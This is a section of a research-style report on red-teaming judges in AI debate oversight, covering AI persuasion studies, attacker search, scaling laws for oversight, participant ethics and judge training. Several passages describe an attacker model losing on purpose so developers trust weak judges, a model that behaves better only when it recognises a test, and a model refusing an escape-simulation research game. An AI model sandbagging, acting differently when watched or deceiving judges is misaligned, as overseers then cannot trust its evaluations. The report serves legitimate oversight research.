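Human studies still matter if the developer argues that the model answers as people would. The model can be wrong only when the person it imitates is wrong or when the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the human error rate plus the rate of disagreement. If people are wrong on 1% of leaf questions and the model disagrees with them on 3%, the model is wrong on at most 4%. That bound exceeds the 3.1% that the prover-estimator protocol could tolerate in the easier of the two cases calculated earlier, although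 the human error rate alone is well within it.

Both rates have to be measured on the questions that trained debaters raise, and even without trained debaters, the available figures for agreement are far below 97%. GPT-4o matched the human verdicts in Rahman and colleagues' debates only about two-thirds of the time. But where it disagreed, its verdict was sometimes better than the human one, so the sum of the two rates can greatly overstate a model's error.

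If the right answers are known, a developer can measure the model's errors directly instead of comparing its verdicts with people's. Otherwise, human verdicts are the only standard available, and a model that imitates them will reproduce people's systematic mistakes and add some of its own.

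## The gap between today's attackers and future debaters

A red-team test can use only the attackers that exist when the team runs it. A worst-case guarantee must also hold against debaters trained later, which may argue better than any person or current model. In the worked example, the judges might withstand an attacker with feedback from 1,000 verdicts and still fail against next year's model. How much this matters depends on how strong present attackers are, what makes them stronger, and whether a team can imitate a stronger one.

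### How persuasive present systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

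| Persuader | Preparation and incentives | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | Prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | The same prizes, their own choice of issues, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
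| AI systems | A prompt to supply information | About 13 |

*Shift towards the persuader's side compared with the control group, from Hackenburg and colleagues.*

All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

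The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Debate protocols often limit length too, as in the study by Khan and colleagues, which allowed 150 words per argument, so much of the measured lead may disappear in a debate. A future system could still become more persuasive per word.

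In an earlier experiment with 76,977 people and 19 models, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes a model more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing in the initial training was associated with about 1.6 more points of opinion change. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the fitted trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing. Prompting a model to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 point.

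Debate training post-trains a model to persuade judges. A red team that uses the newest general-purpose model may therefore test a much weaker attacker than the same model would become after training on judges' verdicts.

### Changing an opinion and winning a verdict

None of these numbers can be converted into a judge's error rate. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little and nobody changed sides, or that a few people changed their minds completely. Hackenburg and colleagues report that 48% of people who began opposed to a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. But a policy proposal has no agreed correct answer, so these changes of mind can't be counted as errors.

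Questions with known answers give a more relevant measure. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people to answer a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. People chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and 35.4% of the time when human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, did.

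*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. In its first experiment, 123 students discussed reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. On the last question, chosen because the student was unsure of it, the model always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded the student 79% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. It succeeded 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could be due to chance. A persuader with no opponent can evidently mislead people about an unfamiliar question far more often than a 13-point shift in political opinion would suggest. These studies lacked the skilled opponent that a debate adds.

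Field evidence points towards weaker effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, that chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force people into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the strong laboratory results have not translated into persuasion in everyday use.

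That reassurance applies poorly to debate, because a judge reads arguments from systems that are openly trying to win. This resembles the 21-point conversation much more than the covert one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, but this fading doesn't help in debate, where the judge gives a verdict within minutes and training uses it immediately.

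### Giving the attacker more search

The simplest way to imitate a stronger debater is to have a current one write many drafts of an argument and keep the best. Suppose the persuasiveness of a model's drafts follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 drafts is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, the best of 1,000 is 3.2, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. If a future model's average draft were 3 standard deviations above today's mean, today's model would need about 450 drafts to match it.

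However, the team has to recognise the best draft. If the scores used for selection correlate with real persuasiveness at 0.59, as Wen and colleagues reported for their imitation of programming judges, the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts is only about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in persuasiveness. The drafts also have to differ. In the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, a model that predicted opinion change picked each reply from at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points for open models but about 0.6 for models that developers had already tuned heavily, perhaps because those models' replies were too alike.

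More elaborate systems search over whole cases. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, built teams of agents from a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The agents searched more than 3 million pieces of debate evidence and criticised one another's drafts. The system won 17 of 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases, with a language model as the judge. Five experienced debate coaches rated samples of its arguments 4.3 out of 5, against 3.7 for human ones. Such scaffolding can make an existing model a stronger attacker.

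More searching will not produce an argument that the model cannot write, such as one built on a subtle mathematical error it does not understand. A short search can also mislead about what a longer one would find, as suggested by the late rise of deceptive strategies in the search by Reedi and colleagues.

### Giving the judge less

A team can weaken the judge instead of strengthening the attacker, for example by allowing five minutes instead of ten, recruiting people with less training, or hiding some of the source material. If these judges withstand the attacker, better-equipped judges should have some safety margin.

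Less confident or less informed people may be easier to persuade. In the first experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, each 10-point drop in a student's initial confidence raised the odds of being persuaded by about 13%. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Differences between attackers may therefore be easier to see with less informed judges.

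A team doesn't know how much of an increase in attacker strength a given handicap on judges simulates, but it could estimate this from existing models. Suppose that judges with ten minutes err 2% of the time against last year's model and 4% against this year's, while judges with five minutes err 4% against last year's. Halving the time then raised the error rate as much as a year of model progress did. Testing five-minute judges against this year's model would roughly predict how ten-minute judges would do against next year's, and the team could check that forecast when the next model arrives.

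Putting judges under time pressure is a poor preview of a stronger attacker if the two cause different mistakes. A hurried judge skips checks, whereas a strong attacker may find a false claim that passes every check. If biology graduates share a wrong belief about crossover trials, giving them five fewer minutes will not reveal it. Some attacks may work better on experts, who can follow a sophisticated but flawed argument that a novice would ignore. Time pressure also handicaps the honest debater, because a judge with too little time cannot follow a good reply. For these reasons, a weakened judge's failure is poor evidence that a normal judge would fail.

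### Fitting a trend across models

A third approach is to measure several generations of attackers and extrapolate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) does this with language models as both overseers and attackers. It gives each model a separate Elo rating for each role in each of four games, then fits these ratings against general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. The fitted curve is flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, then flattens again when more ability no longer helps.

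In the debate game, the judge's rating rose with its general ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat. In a game about hidden backdoors in code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did. Debate therefore looks comparatively favourable to oversight. But the study's estimate of success when the debaters are 400 points more able than the judge is only 51.7%, and guessing would succeed half the time. The estimates for the other games, where guessing rarely wins, are 9 to 14%.

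Engels and colleagues expected the flat line for debaters because, when one model argues both sides, its gains in lying and in refuting lies can cancel out. Human judges don't improve with each generation of models, so their accuracy will hold up only if the debaters' line really is flat.

Even a slow rise in the judge's error rate could be enough to violate a theorem's assumptions. On the Elo scale, a judge who errs on 1% of leaf questions leads the attacker by about 800 points, and the 3.1% error limit from the easier prover-estimator case corresponds to a lead of about 600. If each generation of attackers gained 50 points on the judge, the judge would reach that limit in about four generations. At an error rate of 3%, 300 verdicts contain about 9 errors, give or take 3, so testing three or four generations with 300 verdicts each could barely distinguish a slow rise from no rise.

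The horizontal axis is also a problem because developers train their models differently. Among models that developers had tuned in their own ways, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found marked differences, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A line through such models partly reflects differences in how developers trained them. Giving every model in the series the same training against judges before plotting the results would be more informative. Engels and colleagues only prompted their models to deceive, since they could not retrain the proprietary ones.

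### Using expert human attackers

Human experts no longer set an upper bound on attacker strength in text persuasion. Coaching the elite debaters raised their effect by only 1 point, which could have been chance, and individual persuaders within each group differed little, so recruiting a better debater may add little. Human attackers are also slow and expensive. At £140 an hour, a canvasser's 14-minute conversation costs about £33.

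Human attackers are still worth including because they may find different attacks. The OpenAI team found its catalogue of tricks by hand, and noticing that "the iceberg" has two meanings is a different skill from changing people's opinions about a policy. Specialists in the subject under debate, or people who have served as judges, may know weaknesses that no model has been rewarded for finding. Models can then produce many variants of whatever these people discover.

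### When the honest side improves too

Both debaters improve, so a stronger attacker does not necessarily weaken the guarantee. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, greater persuasiveness helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

The opponent has to provide most of this protection, because audiences seem to provide little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 people, and the truth had no consistent advantage. A later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments, which is encouraging for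 debate, although the persuader had no chance to answer the correction.

Today's dishonest debaters may also have a handicap that training could remove. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 dilemmas with no agreed answer, and a weaker model judged them. The debaters were more persuasive when they defended the position they already favoured. If the same holds for questions of fact, a model that knows the right answer argues less well against it. But debate training rewards winning from either side, so the handicap could shrink. One hint of this is that another model in the study rated the arguments that went against the debaters' beliefs as better written.

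Equal ability between debaters may not be enough either, depending on the rules. If a claim takes 15 words to make and 45 to refute, and each debater has 150 words, a dishonest debater can make ten false claims and the honest one can refute only three. Protocols that settle the debate on one disputed claim remove this advantage, because the honest debater needs to refute only that claim. Obfuscated arguments are a separate danger, however able the honest debater is.

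### Attackers that hold back

An attack may also fail because the attacker did not try. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play the game that Engels and colleagues used to simulate an AI's escape. Safety training can also leave a model willing to defend a false answer but reluctant to invent evidence for it.

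An attacker's refusals can make judges look more reliable than they are. Suppose an attacker refuses on 80% of 300 questions and fools the judge on 10% of the other 60. It causes about 6 errors, which is within the worked example's limit of 8, but the 10% error rate on genuine attempts is twice what the claim allows. The team should therefore report refusals separately and calculate the error rate over genuine attempts. It could also use a version of the model without the safety training that causes the refusals.

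Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. If the attacker is the same kind of system that the developer wants debate to align, and it already has aims of its own, it could lose on purpose so that the developer trusts weak judges. Rewarding the attacker for each wrong verdict makes losing on purpose more difficult, because training should reinforce whatever succeeds, but training can't reinforce the model's best arguments if it never tries them.

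The team can detect part of the problem by checking whether the model finds planted weaknesses and whether it argues much better for true answers than for false ones. It can also ask skilled people to improve the model's failed arguments. If a few minutes of editing turns many failures into successes, the original result reflected low effort or poor technique. None of these checks would expose a system that recognised them as tests and tried harder only during them.

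### The claim that a test supports

The strongest conclusion is therefore limited to a tested strength. For the literature review, it might be:

> Biology graduates judged debates between this model, as the attacker, and a copy with the same training. The attacker had been trained on 1,000 of the graduates' verdicts and was limited to one paragraph. With ten minutes per question, the graduates were wrong on fewer than 5% of this review's questions.

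"Equal strength" in such a claim means equal access to training, search and evidence, which the team can check, and similar skill at arguing, which it has to measure. A description of the attacker's strength should include the size of its search and the evidence that it was trying. A model's name or release date is not enough to describe its strength, since two versions of GPT-4o differed so much.

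The claim covers a later debater only if that debater is no better at misleading these judges than the attackers already tested. The team can check this by having the later debater argue for the same kinds of false claims before new judges, against an opponent that has improved as much. Results from handicapped judges and from a trend across models can support a forecast for attackers beyond the tested range, provided the team states how it converted the judges' handicap into attacker skill or which curve it fitted to the trend.

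## Deceiving participants, consent and debriefing

A red-team test tries to make people believe false things, and a stronger attacker will succeed more often. The team therefore has to decide what to tell participants before and after the test, and which tactics to forbid. Some protections for participants also lower the error rate that the test measures.

### What the judges know

"Deception" covers several different arrangements. With an *announced adversary*, judges know that one debater may be lying and agree to judge on that basis. Judges in real debate training would know this too, so announcing it makes the test more realistic as well as fairer.

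With an *undisclosed tactic*, judges know about the adversary but not which manipulation the researchers are studying. A red-team test needs this because a judge told that one side will use empty jargon will look for it, and a judge in real training would have no such hint. The researchers withhold a detail but don't have to say anything false.

In a *covert study*, people don't know they are taking part in research, or don't know they are dealing with an AI. For example, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told participants that they were in a study, but not whether their partner was a person or an AI.

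A red-team test doesn't need a covert design, and hiding the AI from judges could distort the result. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were easier to persuade, because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind. If debate judges react the same way, a test that passed its debaters off as people would make judges look harder to mislead than they are.

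### The rules

The main US rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*, which researchers call the Common Rule. They apply to research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate, so an AI company that funds its own tests of judges may not be covered. Institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that review such research, can allow deception in two ways.

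The simpler way is an exemption for *benign behavioural interventions*, which are brief, harmless activities for adults, such as solving puzzles, that are unlikely to do lasting damage or to offend or embarrass anyone. Participants must agree in advance. If the study misleads them about its nature or purposes, they must first be told that they will be unaware of these or misled about them. A consent form could meet this condition by explaining that some arguments are designed to mislead and that the researchers will reveal the full purpose at the end. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, reasoned in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that a full review adds little when the risk is low and people have agreed in advance.

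Alternatively, an IRB can approve a consent form that omits some of the usual information, such as the study's purpose. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or routine tests. The research must be impracticable without the omission, and the omission must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must supply the missing information afterwards. The IRB cannot waive the requirement to tell people what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part.

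This last requirement matters for the development group because the team uses its verdicts to train an attacker to mislead people. Some participants would refuse to take part if they knew this. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) likewise rules out deceiving people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. The consent form should therefore explain how the team will use the verdicts, which it can do without revealing anything about the arguments.

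The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) sets a stricter professional standard for psychologists. They may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research they expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. A task force is revising the code, according to the association's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

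The right to withdraw can bias an error rate, because judges who feel foolish may be the most likely to withdraw. In the worked example, 22 errors among 300 judges were enough to refute the claim. If 11 of the 22 misled judges withdrew and nobody else did, the error rate would fall to 11 in 289, or 3.8%, and the result would be inconclusive. The team can report how many people withdrew and check whether its conclusion would hold if all of them had been wrong.

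The United Kingdom has no single regulation of this kind for behavioural research, so university committees rely largely on professional codes. The British Psychological Society's Code of Human Research Ethics distinguishes between withholding a hypothesis and giving participants a false account of the study. It treats deception as inappropriate if participants are likely to object or feel discomfort or anger when they learn of it. In the European Union, data protection law adds special limits on using information about people's ethnic origin and political opinions.

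### Fictional mysteries and paid volunteers

Liu and colleagues' study of rhetorical tricks involved very little deception. Participants consented and were paid, and judges could see that at least one of the two accusations was wrong. The stories were fictional and excluded serious crime, so a participant who left with the wrong culprit in mind was mistaken only about a fictional event. The researchers revealed the specific bias only after each participant gave a verdict.

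Liu and colleagues report that their university's IRB did not formally classify the study as human subjects research, so it received no formal review. Other boards may disagree. Under the Common Rule, human subjects include living people about whom a researcher obtains information by interacting with them, and this study measured how rhetoric changed people's verdicts. The exemption for benign interventions seems to fit better. Under the guidance at Brown University, where Liu and colleagues work, that exemption requires participants to agree in advance to any deception.

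### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, accounts run by the researchers replied to 1,061 posts with AI-written comments.

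According to the team's preliminary report, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a model first guessed some posters' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. Language models then wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content. About 18% of the personalised replies and 17% of those written without personal details won a delta, compared with 3% of human replies.

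The people who wrote the posts had not agreed to take part and did not know that a machine was answering them. Some of the AI accounts were presented as belonging to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The prompt for the profiling model also falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

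The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that members had asked for arguments against their views, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, replied that manipulating people without their consent is not low-risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University thought the study had damaged the forum, since members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), said that researchers must inform participants about potential risks, even low ones.

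404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee, which had reviewed the project beforehand, considered it exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the rules. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. At first it argued that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, but the researchers then decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and considered legal action. The committee announced stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

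Tomaino's experiments support the researchers' point about disclosure, since they suggest that people who knew they were answering an AI would have responded differently. Critics could reply that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That method avoids experimenting on members, but it cannot show whether the people who wrote the posts would have changed their minds.

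A covert design like this one would be of little use for testing debate judges. The opinions on the forum mostly have no correct answer, so awarding a delta does not count as an error. The researchers had to discard 583 of the 1,061 posts because those posts were later deleted. They also could not ask participants why a reply had persuaded them or check that the participants were human.

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments released from the case, suggests that future guidelines may need to require community consultation and disclosure of AI authorship, and to ban impersonation. Disclosure can still miss some participants. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) identified its accounts as research bots in their profiles but not in each post, and acknowledges that some members may not have noticed.

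Recent laboratory studies of AI persuasion get participants' consent and give them a full explanation afterwards. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the AI had a hidden incentive to steer the participant. The researchers treated this as deception that participants had authorised, avoided extreme scenarios and revealed the incentive at the end. The debriefing in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) included the instructions given to the model.

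### Whether debriefing works

Telling people that something was false does not always remove its influence. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Readers who remembered the correction often still used the flammable materials to explain the fire. The effect was weaker when the reports gave another cause, such as evidence of arson.

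In 1975, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard found a similar problem with debriefing itself. They gave people false scores on an unfamiliar task and then explained that the scores were assigned at random. Many participants still judged their own ability by the scores. An extended debriefing, which also explained how first impressions outlast the evidence for them, generally removed participants' false beliefs about themselves.

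More recent results are encouraging. In *Debriefing works* (2023), Greene and colleagues contacted 1,547 people a week after showing them invented news stories about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False memories and beliefs about the stories had declined. In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues warned participants in the consent form that information might be inaccurate. Everyone who had talked to an AI promoting a conspiracy theory received a structured correction before leaving, which reversed the AI's effect.

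Debriefing may be harder in a red-team test, because the attacker's best arguments are those that still misled judges after an honest opponent had replied. Telling judges that "some arguments were false" is unlikely to be enough. The experiments by Johnson and Seifert and by Ross and colleagues suggest giving the judge the right answer, the evidence for it and an explanation of how the argument misled people. If the argument was obfuscated, nobody may be able to point to the flaw, so the researchers can offer only the right answer and the reason they trust it. In either case, they should ask the judge the question again after the debriefing, and once more a week later if the topic matters outside the study.

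If the team fully explains the winning tactic right after a session, participants from recruitment sites may tell each other about it, and the confirmation group could learn it before its own session. The team can correct each false claim immediately and describe the tactic after data collection ends.

Misled judges may also lose money. Liu and colleagues paid a $0.50 bonus for a correct verdict, and a strong attacker would cause many judges to miss such a bonus. In the worked example, paying it to all 1,500 confirmation judges, whatever their verdict, would cost at most $750. The team should not announce this payment in advance, because judges would then have less reason to try.

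### How protections change the error rate

Protections for participants make a test less severe if they remove something a real attacker would use. A failure still refutes the claim, but a pass covers only the attacks the protections allowed.

Excluding sensitive topics can hide a large error rate. Suppose the team leaves out 40% of the questions in the literature review because they concern treatments for suicidal patients. If judges are wrong on 2% of the remaining questions and 10% of the excluded ones, their overall error rate is 5.2%, which is above the 5% limit. But the test measures only 2%, so the judges pass. If the excluded topics made up only 2% of the questions, the overall rate could not exceed about 4%, even if judges got every excluded question wrong. The team should therefore report what share of the intended questions it left out.

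Limits on tactics matter less when the debate protocol can enforce them. If software checks every quotation, a trained debater couldn't use invented ones anyway, so forbidding them in the test loses nothing. But if the protocol lets debaters assert facts that nobody checks, a ban on invented facts makes the judges look more reliable than they are. Forbidding personalisation probably loses little. On Reddit it raised the success rate only from about 17% to 18%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and it also made little difference in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

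The test should include any warning that real judges would also receive, but a stronger one, added only to protect participants, may make them more careful or more suspicious of true claims too. Consent can also change who takes part, since people who expect to be easily misled may decline. A team can get a rough idea of what the test misses because of its restrictions on the attacker by running the attacker with and without them against model judges, which deceives nobody.

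### Publishing arguments that mislead

Under the Common Rule, IRBs should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board may therefore approve a red-team test without considering what others could do with the results, so the team has to consider that itself.

Liu and colleagues released all 68 of their dialogues, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues released their code and replication materials, which lets others check the work and look for defences. An argument that frames an innocent suspect in a detective story is of little use to a propagandist. A trained attacker is more dangerous because it can write new arguments on other subjects. A model of human judges is also more dangerous because someone could use it to train an attacker.

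Publishing an attack also affects later tests. Developers train language models on public text, so future debaters could learn the attack, and people who have read it are no longer fresh judges. But if a team publishes nothing, other researchers can't tell how thoroughly it searched or fix the weakness it found. A reasonable compromise is to publish the error rates, the search method and some harmless examples, and to share the full set of arguments with researchers who agree to conditions. Publishing a hash of the full set would let them confirm that nobody has altered it.

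### Checklist for a red-team test

- Ask an independent ethics board to review the plan, even if the law does not require it.
- Test only people who have agreed to take part. Tell them that AI systems wrote the arguments, that some arguments are designed to mislead and that a full explanation will follow.
- Tell the development group that its verdicts will help to train a system to mislead people.
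- Choose questions on which a false belief would do little harm, and record what share of the intended questions this excludes.
- List the tactics that the attacker may not use, and include that list in the claim.
- Decide before the test how to treat people who withdraw.
- After each verdict, give the right answer and explain what was wrong with the argument. Then ask the question again.
- Set a limit on how many people may still believe the false claim after debriefing, and pause the study if the number exceeds it.
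- Pay misled judges the bonus they would otherwise lose.
- Decide before the search begins who will have access to the winning arguments and the trained attacker.

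## Training judges and changing procedures to resist manipulation

Suppose the red-team test of the literature review produces the saturating curve, with the biology graduates making 26 errors in 300 verdicts. The team could train the graduates or change the rules they judge under. If the judge is a model, the team could retrain it on the arguments that fooled it.

A remedy has to pass two tests. In a *held-out attack test*, the improved judges face kinds of manipulation that their training did not cover. If they fail, they have learned to resist only particular tricks, and a debater can switch to others. In an *honest-argument test*, they judge true claims whose defence is long, technical or surprising, and they must do no worse than before. A drop in performance here means the remedy has made them harder to persuade in general, even of true claims.

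### Suspicion and discernment

Suppose that untrained graduates accept 5% of false claims and reject 5% of true ones. After seeing examples of misleading arguments, they accept 2% of false claims. They may have become better at telling true claims from false ones, or they may need more convincing before they accept any claim.

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. In its simplest form, the apparent plausibility of true claims follows a bell curve, and that of false claims follows another with a lower mean. The judge accepts any claim whose plausibility is above a threshold. If training only raises the threshold until the judge accepts 2% of false claims, the judge rejects 10.8% of true ones.

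| | Untrained | More suspicious | More discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| True claims rejected | 5% | 10.8% | 5% |
| Errors in 1,000 verdicts if half the claims are false | 50 | 64 | 35 |
| Errors in 1,000 verdicts if a tenth are false | 50 | 99 | 47 |
| Chance of rejecting at least one of ten true subclaims | 40% | 68% | 40% |

*Invented example. The last row assumes independent errors.*

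A test that used only false claims would give the suspicious and the discerning judges the same score. But if a tenth of the claims are false, training has doubled the suspicious judges' errors. The last row matters when a dishonest debater attacks a true answer. If the answer rests on ten true subclaims and the debater knows the judges' weaknesses, it can dispute whichever subclaim they will reject. Training judges to be sceptical makes this attack more likely to work.

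### Practice, warnings and checklists

There is little evidence that training protects human judges from a manipulative debater. Liu and colleagues gave every participant a practice round with immediate feedback before the main debate, and rhetorical tricks still moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. Because no one skipped the practice round, we can't tell whether it reduced the shift. One round is also very little training.

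A more hopeful result from the same study is that participants who identified the manipulated side had chosen it only about half the time. If spotting a trick caused people to discount it, teaching everyone to spot tricks might remove nearly all of the manipulated side's advantage. But this is a correlation among people who received the same training, and those who spotted the trick may have been more careful readers. To test whether training helps, a researcher would have to train a randomly chosen half of the judges and compare the two halves.

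Another correlation suggests teaching judges to focus on physical evidence. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on it were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Liu and colleagues warn that directing people's attention to such evidence might not make them more accurate. Any benefit might also depend on the question, since arguments in theoretical physics offer no equivalent evidence.

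General warnings seem to do little. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI labels, generic warnings and information about sources did not protect people enough from persuasive but unsound content. Debate judges already know that one side may be lying, so a further warning would mostly make them harder to convince.

Checklists have a longer history in the courts. *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, argued that trial judges often decide by quick intuition, and proposed aids such as checklists to make them deliberate. Liu and colleagues say such interventions have reduced the variation between judges, and suggest that debate judges could likewise rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before giving a verdict.

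A checklist could reduce variation among judges without reducing their errors. If five judges split three to two over a false claim, for example, a checklist could lead all five to accept it. A debater rewarded by judges who use a fixed checklist could also learn to supply something plausible under every heading. Similarly, the programming model that Wen and colleagues trained against a couple of easy tests learned to write wrong programs that passed the tests people ran. A checklist is most useful where an item requires the judge to look something up, such as a result in a cited study, because the debater's writing cannot add a missing result to the study.

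Experience may teach judges norms as well as facts. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters and judges worked together for months, discuss a norm of penalising exposed lies, under which a debater caught in one falsehood loses much of its credibility on everything else. They expect the norm to become more useful as debaters improve. But it also gives a dishonest debater a reason to make an honest opponent's mistake look like a lie, so judges have to be able to tell mistakes from lies.

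### Inoculation

Psychologists have studied a related form of training, called *inoculation*, against online misinformation. People see a weakened example of a manipulation technique and an explanation of how it works before they encounter real uses of it. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported experiments with short videos about techniques such as false dichotomies and emotionally manipulative language. When they ran the videos as YouTube advertisements, viewers became about 5% better at recognising the techniques on a question asked within a day.

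The effect of inoculation fades. In experiments that Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published in 2021, people who played a game in which they produced fake news afterwards rated misleading headlines as less reliable. The effect lasted at least three months when the researchers tested the players at regular intervals, but without those tests it was no longer statistically significant after two months. A developer who inoculated debate judges would therefore have to refresh the training regularly and measure the judges' performance at the end of each interval, when the protection is weakest.

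Some of this protection may come from suspicion. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier studies of inoculation games using signal detection theory. The games made players more inclined to call any item false, as the suspicious judges in the table do, but did not improve players' ability to tell true news from false.

These studies concern headlines and posts that people assess in a few seconds. A debate judge has more time and an opponent's reply to read, which might make training more effective. But a trained debater can drop a technique that judges have learned to recognise, whereas the headlines in an experiment stay the same.

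### Several judges

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic judge errors can let dishonest debaters win, and propose diverse juries as a possible remedy. The mathematics behind juries is the Condorcet jury theorem. As *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* states it, adding reviewers makes a group more accurate if they answer independently and each is right with probability above one half.

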